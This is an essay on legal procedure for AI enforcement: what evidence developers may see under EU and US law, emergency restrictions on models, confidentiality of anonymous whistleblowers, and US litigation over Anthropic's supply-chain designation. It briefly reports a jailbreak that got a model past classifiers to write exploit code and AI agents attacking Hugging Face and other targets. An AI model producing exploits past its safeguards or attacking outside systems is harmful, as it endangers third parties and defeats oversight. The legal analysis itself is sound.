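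EU competition law has stricter rules on duration. Under Regulation 1/2003, interim measures must run for a specified period, which the Commission can renew if necessary. That period can still be long. In 2019, the Commission imposed interim measures on the chipmaker Broadcom for up to three years.

### What an emergency order should contain

A developer can't answer a bare claim of a "national security threat". In the Fable letter, officials could have specified the date on which a tester got the model to write exploit code, the model version, the prompts and the vulnerability, and explained why they believed the technique would work on harder targets. They could have done this without naming Amazon, and could have put the prompts in an annex for Anthropic alone. If they also had secret intelligence about Chinese hackers, they could have disclosed that they were relying on it and withheld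 the details. Written grounds would also have prevented much of the later argument over what officials asked for and whether Amodei refused.

The order should also have an end date, because testing may change the evidence. In the earlier worked example, an anonymous report made a defect 34% likely, which was above the 25% threshold for a two-week restriction. A laboratory could test the model during those two weeks. If it found nothing, the probability would fall to 10% and the restriction should end. If it confirmed the defect, the probability would rise to 89%, above the 50% threshold for a six-week restriction. With a fixed end date, the authority has to produce better evidence or let the model return. Nobody has to arrange the test under an order that lasts "until further notice". Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes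 that phrase from Lutnick's second letter, two weeks after the first.

The order should restrict no more than is needed to stop the danger. The Fable letter restricted access by nationality, which had little to do with the jailbreak. An American criminal could use the technique as well as a foreign one, and the foreign nationals barred from the model included some of the engineers who might have fixed the problem. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so the distinction did not hold in practice.

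The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was weaker still. Its users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little new. The government may have worried about foreign employees at the organisations using it, but it could have asked for a list of them.

A narrower measure for Fable 5 might have been to block the reported technique, or all cybersecurity requests, until the new classifier was ready. But the technique had already got past one set of classifiers and might also get past a broader one. Officials who doubted the filter could reasonably have wanted the model offline for a few days while CAISI tested it, though that argument weakens each day the test doesn't happen.

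Finally, the order should set a date for a hearing, within days if the model is already in wide use. Someone other than the official who signed the order should preside. In the Fable case, the hearing could have focused on a technical comparison, with CAISI or an outside laboratory running Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and several public models, against both easy and hard targets. The authority should have to justify any extension, since it chose to act before proving its case. The hearing could be closed to keep the prompts secret, but customers should be able to submit evidence of their losses from the suspension, because a developer negotiating for its own model's return may have little reason to argue for a small firm like Legion.

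## What an accused developer may see under European Union law

In the EU, a developer facing a fine receives the case against it in writing and can then ask for the evidence, whereas Anthropic had to answer the Fable letter without written reasons. The European Commission set out the procedure in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

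Suppose an employee sends the AI Office an anonymous memo through its whistleblower tool. She writes that on 12 March her company tested whether its model could break into a simulated power-station network, and that the model succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts. The safety report the company later sent to the AI Office mentioned only an earlier test, in which the model succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts. She adds that a manager told four people at a meeting to leave the March test out, and she attaches a screenshot of the results.

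### Requests for information

The AI Office would probably start by asking the developer for its test records. Article 91 of the AI Act requires such a request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Office doesn't have to reveal what prompted the request. If it asked for the log of the 12 March test, the developer would know that somebody familiar with that test had talked. The Office could get the same log and reveal much less by asking for the records of every cybersecurity test since January.

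The developer can't demand the memo because it doesn't have access to the file yet, but it still has to answer truthfully. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, an incomplete answer is a separate ground for fining a provider of a general-purpose model. The developer could therefore be fined for leaving out the March test a second time, even if the original omission turns out to be lawful.

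The Commission had not gone beyond such requests by mid-October 2026, as far as news reports show. Mondaq dates the first ones to 29 August. The Commission sent one set, about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release, to companies it did not name. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI over attacks by their agents on Hugging Face and other outside targets. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated it as the first test of the AI Act's enforcement. But Punto Informatico describes only requests for information on the same subjects as the safety requests of August, so neither company would have had a right to see the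 Commission's file yet. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it applies once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

### The reply on paper

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Commission's March draft set the minimum at 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or very roughly 40,000 words. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are a reasonable length. In the invented case, the developer could put the test logs in an annex and use the 50 pages to argue that the March test was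 invalid because someone had left the network's password in the model's instructions.

In EU competition cases, companies can ask for an oral hearing, and a hearing officer from outside the investigating team settles disputes about access to documents. The AI regulation provides for neither, so the Commission itself decides what the developer may see. The lack of a hearing matters here because part of the memo concerns what a manager said aloud to four people, which can't be resolved by checking logs.

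The developer can submit signed statements from everyone at the meeting, but collecting them could expose the person who wrote the memo. If three of the four sign a statement that the manager gave no such instruction and the fourth asks for time to think, the developer can make a good guess at who wrote it. The developer has a legitimate reason to ask for the statements even if it doesn't want to identify her.

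### Redacted copies and the confidentiality ring

Once the developer receives the findings, it can ask for access to the file. Officials give it a copy of every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. The regulation doesn't specify whether an informant's identity counts as confidential, but it probably does. *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement* (Hinck and van den Boom, 2025) explains that the parallel rules under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, can protect the identity of a business with a legitimate fear of commercial retaliation. It adds that redacting details to hide an informant limits the accused company's access to the file.

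The memo carries no name, so officials would have to look for anything else in it that points to its author.

| Detail in the memo | How it helps the developer | What it gives away | Possible wording in the redacted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test of 12 March, with 14 successes in 40 | It can find the log | The author knew the result of that test | "A test in the first quarter with a much higher success rate" |
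| The manager's instruction to four people | It can ask those present | The author may be one of the four | "A manager gave an instruction to omit the test" |
| The screenshot | It can compare the image with its records and check for forgery | The time of the screenshot, and perhaps the account that opened the page | A typed copy of the figures |
| The author's phrasing | Very little | Colleagues may recognise her style | A summary in an official's words |

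If officials made all four changes, the developer would know that it was accused of hiding a bad test. But it may have run thirty tests that quarter, so it might not know which one was meant, and it could not check whether the screenshot was genuine.

The developer's outside advisers see more. Article 8(3) requires the Commission to show the unredacted file to a "confidentiality ring" of a limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has hired and named in advance. None of them may work for the developer as an employee when the Commission sets the terms, and they may not pass on what they read to anyone who hasn't signed those terms. The Commission can require them to read some documents at its offices.

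An expert who joins the developer or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation has to tell the Commission and assure it that she no longer has access to the documents. The regulation doesn't forbid the move. AI specialists often change employers within a small group of companies, so the memo's author might work alongside someone who has read it in full.

In the invented case, the outside experts would learn about 12 March and could examine the original screenshot. They couldn't ask the developer's engineers what went wrong that day, because the question would give away the date. They could ask for the logs of all thirty tests and look for the password themselves, but they could miss a mistake that an engineer who had been there might have explained in a minute.

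A source who has given the AI Office her name may be worse off at this stage than one who hasn't, because the unredacted documents may contain it. The Commission can withhold or partly redact a document even from the ring, but only in exceptional circumstances and only if the likely harm to whoever submitted it outweighs the importance of the full document for the right to be heard. An official could reasonably decide that a name adds little to a memo when the logs confirm what it alleges. If the memo is the only evidence of what the manager said, its author's position and motives matter much more, which weakens her claim to secrecy.

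Article 8(11) also allows the Commission to provide redacted copies instead of using a confidentiality ring, to avoid a disproportionate delay or administrative burden. In that case, nobody on the developer's side would have read the full memo.

The 21 days may also run out before the developer can read a fuller version of the file. Its outside advisers have one week after receiving the file to request a version their client may read, and the Commission grants such requests only if the developer can't properly defend itself otherwise. Suppose the advisers get the file on day 4 and make their request on day 11. The Commission tells the author the same day that it intends to disclose a passage she considers confidential, and she has until day 18 to object. Even if the Commission overrules her at once, it must wait at least another week, until day 25, before disclosing the passage. The developer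 can ask for an extension, but must do so before the original deadline and give reasons.

### Papers that stay closed

Even members of the confidentiality ring cannot see some documents. Article 8(5) excludes confidential information, correspondence and internal documents of the Commission, of national authorities and of the AI Act's advisory bodies, including the scientific panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The rule lets officials write frankly, so someone who thinks a case is weak can say so in a note without giving the developer an argument.

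The panel's papers could matter in the investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Punto Informatico, the AI Office sent its requests to the two companies on the panel's advice. If preliminary findings follow, the companies won't normally see what the experts told the Office.

The Commission may still disclose and use information from closed papers when it needs that information to prove an infringement. In the invented case, a panel member might have written that 14 successes in 40 showed a serious danger. The Commission could cite her note in its findings, and the developer would then receive a copy, perhaps with redactions. If another member had written that the simulated network was too easy to break into, the exception wouldn't help the developer, because the Commission wouldn't need that note to prove an infringement. The developer would first have to find out that the note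 existed, and then argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles it to more than the regulation gives.

It's also unclear whether "correspondence" includes the AI Office's messages with the author through the anonymous inbox. The comparable rule in competition law excludes only correspondence between authorities. If the AI Office read the term more broadly, the ring could see the memo but not a later message in which the author admitted that she had heard about the meeting from a colleague.

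### Whether the author has agreed to disclosure

Article 9(2) requires the Commission to tell people who voluntarily give it documents that it may grant access to them under Article 8, and the regulation treats those people as having agreed to that access. This may surprise an employee who used a tool because it promised anonymity.

The rule and the promise are compatible if the whistleblower has agreed only to access on Article 8's terms, which include redaction and, in exceptional cases, refusal. On that reading, the developer may learn what she alleges but not who she is. This works when officials can separate the allegation from its author. They can't fully do so with this memo, and the confidentiality ring gets the original. The tool's policy, as AIWI describes it, requires her consent before staff identify her to third parties such as the developer's lawyers, and an agreement that the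 regulation merely presumes is a poor substitute for that consent.

Before it opens the file to anyone, the Commission could ask the memo's anonymous author through the inbox which details she considers dangerous. The regulation allows it to ask people to mark confidential passages and supply a redacted version. If they don't answer in time, it may treat the document as containing nothing confidential. That rule makes sense for a company that ignores official letters, but an anonymous author may have stopped checking the inbox out of fear, so her failure to reply isn't evidence that the memo is safe to disclose. The AI Office has discretion and could decide not to apply the rule to anonymous sources.

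Her lawyer might argue that Article 9(2) doesn't apply to her because it covers documents that the Commission obtained for the purposes of proceedings it had opened, and the memo arrived before then. But Article 9(1), which protects confidential information, uses the same words, so if the memo falls outside Article 9(2), it probably falls outside Article 9(1) too.

Hinck and van den Boom want the Commission to explain in the Digital Markets Act's whistleblower tool how it will protect informants' identities and who will have access to them. The AI Act tool should include the same information. If the informant knew from the form that outside lawyers might read her complete text, she could leave out the meeting or take the risk.

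### The Whistleblower Directive and the Commission

Article 16 of the EU Whistleblower Directive gives reporters more definite protection. An authority may not reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond the staff who handle reports unless the reporter explicitly consents. The rule also covers details that could identify the reporter. OSIG, Luxembourg's whistleblowing office, gives the same undertaking to people who approach it. EthicsPortal, a blog, points out that an official who pastes a report into a commercial language model shares it with people outside the authorised staff. In an AI case, those people might work for the accused developer.

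Article 16 makes an exception when EU or national law requires disclosure in a national authority's investigation or in court proceedings, including to protect the rights of the accused. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The authority must tell the reporter beforehand and explain its reasons in writing, unless the warning would jeopardise the investigation.

Article 22 of the Directive guarantees the accused, whether a company or a person, the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and access to the file. It also requires authorities to protect the identity of the accused while the investigation lasts, so in the invented case they would have to protect the manager's identity as well as the developer's. When a company can't answer an accusation without a detail that identifies the reporter, the only guidance in the Directive is the test of necessity and proportionality.

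Both articles impose duties on member states, so they don't directly bind the Commission. Hinck and van den Boom describe the same mismatch under the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission alone enforces although the Directive leaves much of the detail to national law. The Directive's protection against retaliation covers reports to the AI Office, so if the developer dismissed an employee for writing to the Office, a national court could protect her. But neither the Directive nor the AI Act clearly specifies what the Office should do with her memo.

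This gap makes little difference to the developer, because the Charter and the implementing regulation already give it a right to be heard and to see the file. The whistleblower depends more on the AI Office's promises. According to AIWI, the Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standard that the Directive sets for national bodies. The European Commission also refers to documented internal procedures for protecting whistleblowers' identities. Such promises have some legal value, since EU courts have held the Commission to rules it published for itself. Taken literally, the Office's promise might even protect her better than national law would, because the exception in Article 16 covers national investigations and court proceedings, but not Commission investigations. However, an internal policy can't override the regulation's requirement to show the file to the confidentiality ring.

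The European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its supervisory regulation forbids it to identify anyone who reports a breach of the relevant EU law, unless that person explicitly consents or a court orders the disclosure. The AI Act contains no equally specific rule for the AI Office.

The European Commission has some binding duties of its own. Its *Whistleblower tool*, the page for its Digital Markets Act channel, cites Regulation 2018/1725, the data-protection law for EU institutions, as the framework for handling informants' data. That law also gives the accused manager a right to ask what personal data the Commission holds about him and where it came from, though the Commission can restrict its answer to protect an investigation or another person.

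Hinck and van den Boom trace the protection of informants' identity in competition law to *Adams v Commission* (1985), in which the Court of Justice recognised a duty of confidence towards informants. Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had given the Commission internal documents about the company's conduct in the vitamin market and asked it to keep his name secret. Officials later gave copies to Roche companies, Roche used them to identify him, and Swiss police arrested him. The Court held the Commission liable for only half of the damage, partly because Adams had not warned it that the documents could identify him. The memo's author would therefore be wise to list any details that could identify her when she sends it.

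### Naming the notifier under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, has a narrower rule about naming sources. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes a user's post or suspends her account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must give reasons, including the facts it relied on, whether someone had reported the content and whether it used automated means. It names the person who reported the content only "where strictly necessary". A user accused of infringing copyright may be unable to judge the claim without knowing who claims to own the work, whereas a user reported for posting a bomb-making recipe can answer from the post itself.

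The rule binds private companies, not the Commission. It may help some customers whom AI companies have suspended, where the companies' services count as hosting. Anthropic already publishes transparency reports under the Act.

The test of strict necessity would also be useful for the memo. The developer doesn't need the author's name to check the figure of 14 in 40 against its logs. To answer the accusation against the manager, it may need to know whether the author was in the room. The Commission could disclose that without naming her, but this would narrow the possible authors to four people.

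### Tests that the developer may not record

The Commission could also test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. Article 2 of the regulation allows it to demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the means of changing the system's state during a test. Under Article 2(3), it can also make the developer stop logging the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

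If the developer could read the test prompts, it could block them overnight without fixing the underlying fault. It might also learn what the Commission suspected. Seeing forty attempts on a simulated power station would lead it to the March test and the people who knew about it.

Without logs, the developer may be unable to reconstruct the test. Suppose the Commission reports in its findings that its testers broke into the simulated network in 12 of 40 attempts. The developer would need to know the prompts, the model version, how attempts were scored, and which tools the model could use. It would also need to know whether the testers had changed the system's state, for example by turning off a safeguard that every customer has. If the developer has to guess at these details when it reruns the test, a different result will prove little.

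Rare faults are even harder to check because the right prompt doesn't always trigger them. If a fault appears in 3% of attempts, someone who repeats the right prompt 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing it. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. A developer that doesn't know how many attempts the testers made can't tell how many it needs to make.

The developer can at least object that an expert appointed to run the test isn't independent, and the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Checking independence wouldn't uncover an honest mistake by an independent tester.

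The Commission could solve most of the problem by keeping its own complete log and putting it in the file, where the ring's technical experts could check it and repeat the test. The regulation doesn't expressly require this. Under a 2005 notice, the Commission gives companies in competition cases the results and methodology of studies it has commissioned, and the same practice would suit AI evaluations. Otherwise, the Commission might treat the log as an internal document and withhold it, at least if it didn't mention the log in its findings.

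A developer that refuses to switch off its logging for the test risks a fine for denying the Commission access. It would do better to comply and ask the Commission in writing, before the test starts, to preserve the prompts, outputs and settings. The developer can also store a copy of the exact model version beforehand, since this doesn't record anything the testers do.

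## What an accused developer may see under United States law

The United States has no equivalent of the European Commission's rules on access to the file in AI cases. An accused developer's access to the evidence depends on which statute the government uses and on the constitutional guarantee of due process. Most of what due process requires on this question was settled by courts in cases about security clearances, foreign investors and suspected terrorist groups. In 2026, two federal courts applied the guarantee to Anthropic and reached opposite results.

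### An engineer's clearance

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist associations, many of them through his former wife. He lost his job and found work as a draftsman at much lower pay. At his hearing the government called no witnesses and relied on confidential reports that he couldn't read. Even the clearance board members had only an investigator's summary and didn't normally see the informants or know who they were.

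The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). Chief Justice Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone for reasons that depend on facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. He thought this mattered even more when the evidence came from people who might misremember or bear a grudge.

The holding was much narrower than that passage. The Court decided only that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the Pentagon to take away a clearance without letting the engineer confront his accusers. It didn't decide whether the Constitution would have allowed such a procedure if it had been authorised. The next year, President Eisenhower issued new rules that promised written reasons and a chance to question adverse witnesses, with exceptions for some confidential informants.

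Under *Greene*, therefore, if a statute lets an agency restrict an AI model but does not mention secret informants, the developer can argue that Congress has not authorised the agency to rely on them. Congress could defeat that argument by adding a sentence to the statute that authorises their use, and the developer would then need a constitutional argument.

### A wind farm near a Navy range

The constitutional argument succeeded in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in and near Navy training airspace in Oregon. The committee, a group of agencies that reviews foreign investment for security risks, told Ralls to stop building. In September 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects.

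Ralls had been able to put its case to the committee, but without seeing the evidence it could only guess whether officials were worried about its owners, its turbines or the sites. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that the government had to tell Ralls what action it was taking, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The earlier chance to argue wasn't enough, because Ralls couldn't address the government's actual concerns without knowing what they were.

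The court didn't require the government to disclose classified evidence, and it didn't review whether the purchase threatened national security. Almost 22 months after the president's order, Ralls won the right to reply.

Suppose an agency restricts an AI model because of an employee's unsigned letter and an intercepted message between foreign spies. The letter probably isn't classified, so under *Ralls* the developer should normally learn what it alleges, though the agency might claim a privilege over details that identify the author. The intercept would stay secret. If it was enough on its own to justify the restriction, the developer could lose even after refuting the whole letter.

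The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has gone a little further. The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity, and in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012) the court held that officials should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the secret material or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. The charity still lost on this point because the judges thought neither step would have changed the outcome.

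In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on its list of "Chinese military companies" (Judge Garcia, 2026). The court required the Pentagon to give a company notice, disclose the unclassified material and accept a written reply before listing it, unless the Pentagon could show a particular need for haste. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected its procedure.

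### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes with very different procedures.

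| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | None required | Notice of the recommendation and, as far as security allows, the information behind it |
| Reply | None required | Within 30 days of the notice |
| Urgent cases | No exception needed, since the supplier gets no notice anyway | The agency may act first, then give notice and consider the reply as soon as practicable |
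| Secret filings in court | No special procedure | The agency may give the judges classified material that the supplier can't see |
| Judicial review | Barred if the Pentagon limits disclosure of its decision, though there are ways round the bar | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

Section 3252 gives suppliers so little protection because Congress was thinking of foreign saboteurs, most of whom have no due-process rights. It requires checks inside the government instead of a reply from the supplier. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which alternatives were considered. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

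According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth skipped several of these steps. He asserted that no less intrusive measures were available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic. Internal checks like these can replace the supplier's reply only if somebody enforces them, and here the gaps became known only because Anthropic sued.

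Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that section 3252's apparently severe bar on judicial review had several gaps. It applies only if the Pentagon limits disclosure, and it doesn't mention constitutional claims. The Pentagon ultimately filed its whole record on the public docket, and the California court reviewed the designation in full. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

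### Notice on 4 March, reasons on 19 March

Anthropic complained that the Pentagon had withheld its reasoning and was retaliating against the company for publicly criticising it. The dispute involved no anonymous informant, but an accusation made without explanation causes some of the same difficulties as an anonymous one, and the dates in this case show the harm that a delay in disclosure can do.

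According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received the section 4713 notice and the section 3252 letter on 4 March, and the written determination under section 4713 on 19 March. The letter stated that Anthropic's products posed a supply-chain risk and that no less intrusive measure would do. It repeated the statute's wording and gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal. Anthropic sued on 9 March and asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay on 11 March, before it had seen the determination. The government answered the motion on 19 March, the same day the determination arrived, and Anthropic's reply was due on 23 March.

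A four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, gave the reasoning for the section 3252 designation. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic could have answered this quickly, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the finished model before use, and Anthropic can't access, alter or switch it off after handing it over. Michael repeated his warning in a declaration on 17 March, but dropped it in his next declaration a week later and wrote only about the risk from future versions.

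The memo also contained a second-hand accusation. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. He later explained that an Anthropic executive, whom he didn't name, had made a remark to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The record doesn't show whether the executive's concern was about ethics, the law or Claude's reliability. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use. If Anthropic had seen the memo before the decision, it could have asked who made the remark, when they made it and exactly what they said.

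Anthropic could not rebut some of the memo with facts. Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust it. Anthropic could dispute whether that was a lawful reason, but it could not deny that it had spoken to the press.

The Pentagon had little reason to delay sharing the memo with Anthropic. The memo was finished before the letters went out, so attaching it would have taken no extra time. It later appeared on a public docket, which makes it hard to argue that it was too sensitive for Anthropic to see.

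### Opposite rulings on the same designation

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider ban on 26 March. Her ruling, reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, found that the government had probably violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. The ruling didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by lawful means.

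Her injunction didn't cover the designation under section 4713. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the panel as saying that what counts as urgent enough to shorten the procedure is a "novel and difficult" question.

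At the argument on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and that the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a customer who doesn't trust a supplier can stop buying from it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". That concern applies to every advanced model, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

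The Pentagon also reconsidered its section 4713 decision, as the statute requires after an urgent designation. On 4 June, three months after the original notice, Anthropic told the court that it had received the result, and the exclusion stayed in force.

On 27 August, Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. On due process, the court reasoned that officials had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected them before they acted. It found no emergency that justified acting before giving notice. The government had argued that section 3252 lets it limit disclosure, but it offered no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from giving notice. The court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

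The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on section 4713 on 25 September, by two to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a chance to respond after the exclusion was enough, given the government's legitimate need to act quickly. It found that a contract dispute had led to the exclusion and rejected the retaliation claim. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

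The two statutes define the risk differently, which explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and Lin saw no basis for treating Anthropic as one. Section 4713 also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority thought Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic doesn't deny training Claude that way. Earlier notice would have helped the company correct the claim about switching Claude off, but that claim mattered little under the majority's reading. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts.

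The different definitions don't explain the disagreement about urgency. The Pentagon may have considered Claude dangerous even though it gave itself 180 days to remove it, just as a hospital may have to keep faulty ventilators running until replacements arrive. But a need to stop relying on Claude doesn't explain why the reasons came fifteen days after the notice. On that point Lin's reasoning is more convincing, although the D.C. Circuit's decision counts for more in future section 4713 cases because that court hears them.

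On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in mid-November. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What courts can review in export-control cases

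A developer has fewer options against an export-control order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. Normally an agency must publish a proposed rule for comment, and a court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support in the record. Congress exempted the Commerce Department from both rules when it acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so a court can't cancel an "is informed" letter simply because the evidence behind it was weak. Lin relied partly on the ordinary standard in ruling against the Pentagon, and that part of her reasoning would not help Anthropic here.

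The exemption doesn't cover civil penalties. Before the department fines a company for breaking export controls, it must offer a formal hearing. Anthropic would therefore have had a hearing on whether it had disobeyed the Fable letter, but not on whether the letter was justified.

A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers, but the standard is demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company accused of using forced labour tried to get off the department's trade blacklist. The D.C. Circuit required it to show that officials had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and ruled that it probably couldn't. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable 5, would likewise have to show that treating access to a remote model as an export was plainly unlawful, not just that another reading of the law was better.

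Courts could probably hear constitutional claims too. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims, even though the law left dismissals to the agency director's discretion, because Congress hadn't clearly barred courts from hearing them. The court in *Ralls* likewise heard a due-process claim although the statute barred review of the president's action. Anthropic could have sued to obtain the unclassified grounds for the Fable letter, or sued for retaliation if it had evidence of it.

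The government could have replied that a ban on exports takes nothing that due process protects, because courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could have answered that the letter also applied to its own engineers and customers inside the United States. Even if Anthropic had won, the ruling might have come too late, since the order lasted eighteen days and Ralls waited almost two years for its ruling.

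### Due process in a system for licensing models

Congress could instead require developers to hold a licence for their most advanced models and let an agency suspend or revoke it. A developer's due process rights would then depend partly on whether it already had the licence. A licence that someone relies on for their business is generally property under the Constitution, as it was for the horse trainer in *Barry v. Barchi*. A first-time applicant has a much weaker claim unless the statute requires the agency to approve everyone who meets stated criteria. An applicant's right to see an anonymous complaint against it could therefore depend on whether the statute says the agency "shall" or "may" grant the licence.

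The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency, before revoking a licence, to describe in writing the facts that may justify doing so and to give the holder a chance to comply. The requirement has exceptions for wilful violations and for public health, interest or safety, and an AI regulator would often invoke safety. If Congress put the licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act, licence holders would lose even this protection, because that Act exempts actions taken under it from the requirement.

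The balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* would determine how much of a hearing the developer gets. If the case rests on a jailbreak, a written reply and a repeat of the test may be enough. If an employee claims that a manager ordered staff to hide a bad result, someone must judge who is telling the truth, and the argument for cross-examination is much stronger. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required welfare officials to let recipients confront adverse witnesses when benefits depended on disputed facts. If the employee is anonymous, the agency would have to prove the manager's order by other means or base the revocation on the test records alone.

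Cost is a weaker reason to limit procedure here than it was in *Perales*, because a licensing system for the most advanced models might cover only a dozen companies. The agency also has less need to hurry before a release, since it can keep the model off the market during the hearing. Delay then costs the developer money but does not expose the public to the model.

Due process would do less for a developer's customers and for some foreign developers. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's approval, even though they might have to move. A business that had built its product on a suspended model would probably be in the same position. Foreign developers without a substantial presence in the United States might have no due-process rights. If Congress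 wanted either group to be able to see or answer the evidence, it would have to say so in the licensing law.

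## Ways to test a source without naming it

If an agency revokes a developer's licence based on an anonymous employee's account, the developer needs a way to challenge that account without learning who gave it. Criminal courts have dealt with this problem for decades, and courts that handle secret intelligence have had to let people answer evidence they aren't allowed to see. Their methods need a judge and usually take months. Regulators and companies could use other methods in an ordinary investigation, and some of these work even when the decision-maker doesn't know who the source is.

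### Witnesses the defence can't question

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, someone charged with a crime may question the witnesses against him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned two men who each could not question a key witness. Al-Khawaja, a doctor, was tried for indecently assaulting two patients. One had died before the trial, so the jury heard her written statement. Tahery was tried for a stabbing, and the only person who claimed to have seen him do it was too frightened to appear. The Court found Al-Khawaja's trial fair because the dead woman had told friends about the assault soon afterwards and the other patient gave a very similar account under questioning. It found Tahery's trial unfair because no comparable evidence supported the absent witness's account.

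The judgment set out three questions. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Absent witnesses and other restrictions on the right to examine witnesses* (2025), the Court also asks them about anonymous testimony:

- **Good reason:** Did the trial court have a good reason to accept evidence that the defence couldn't test? Death and fear of retaliation are the usual ones.
- **Sole or decisive evidence:** Was it the only evidence, or likely to determine the outcome? The stronger the corroboration, the less likely it is to be decisive.
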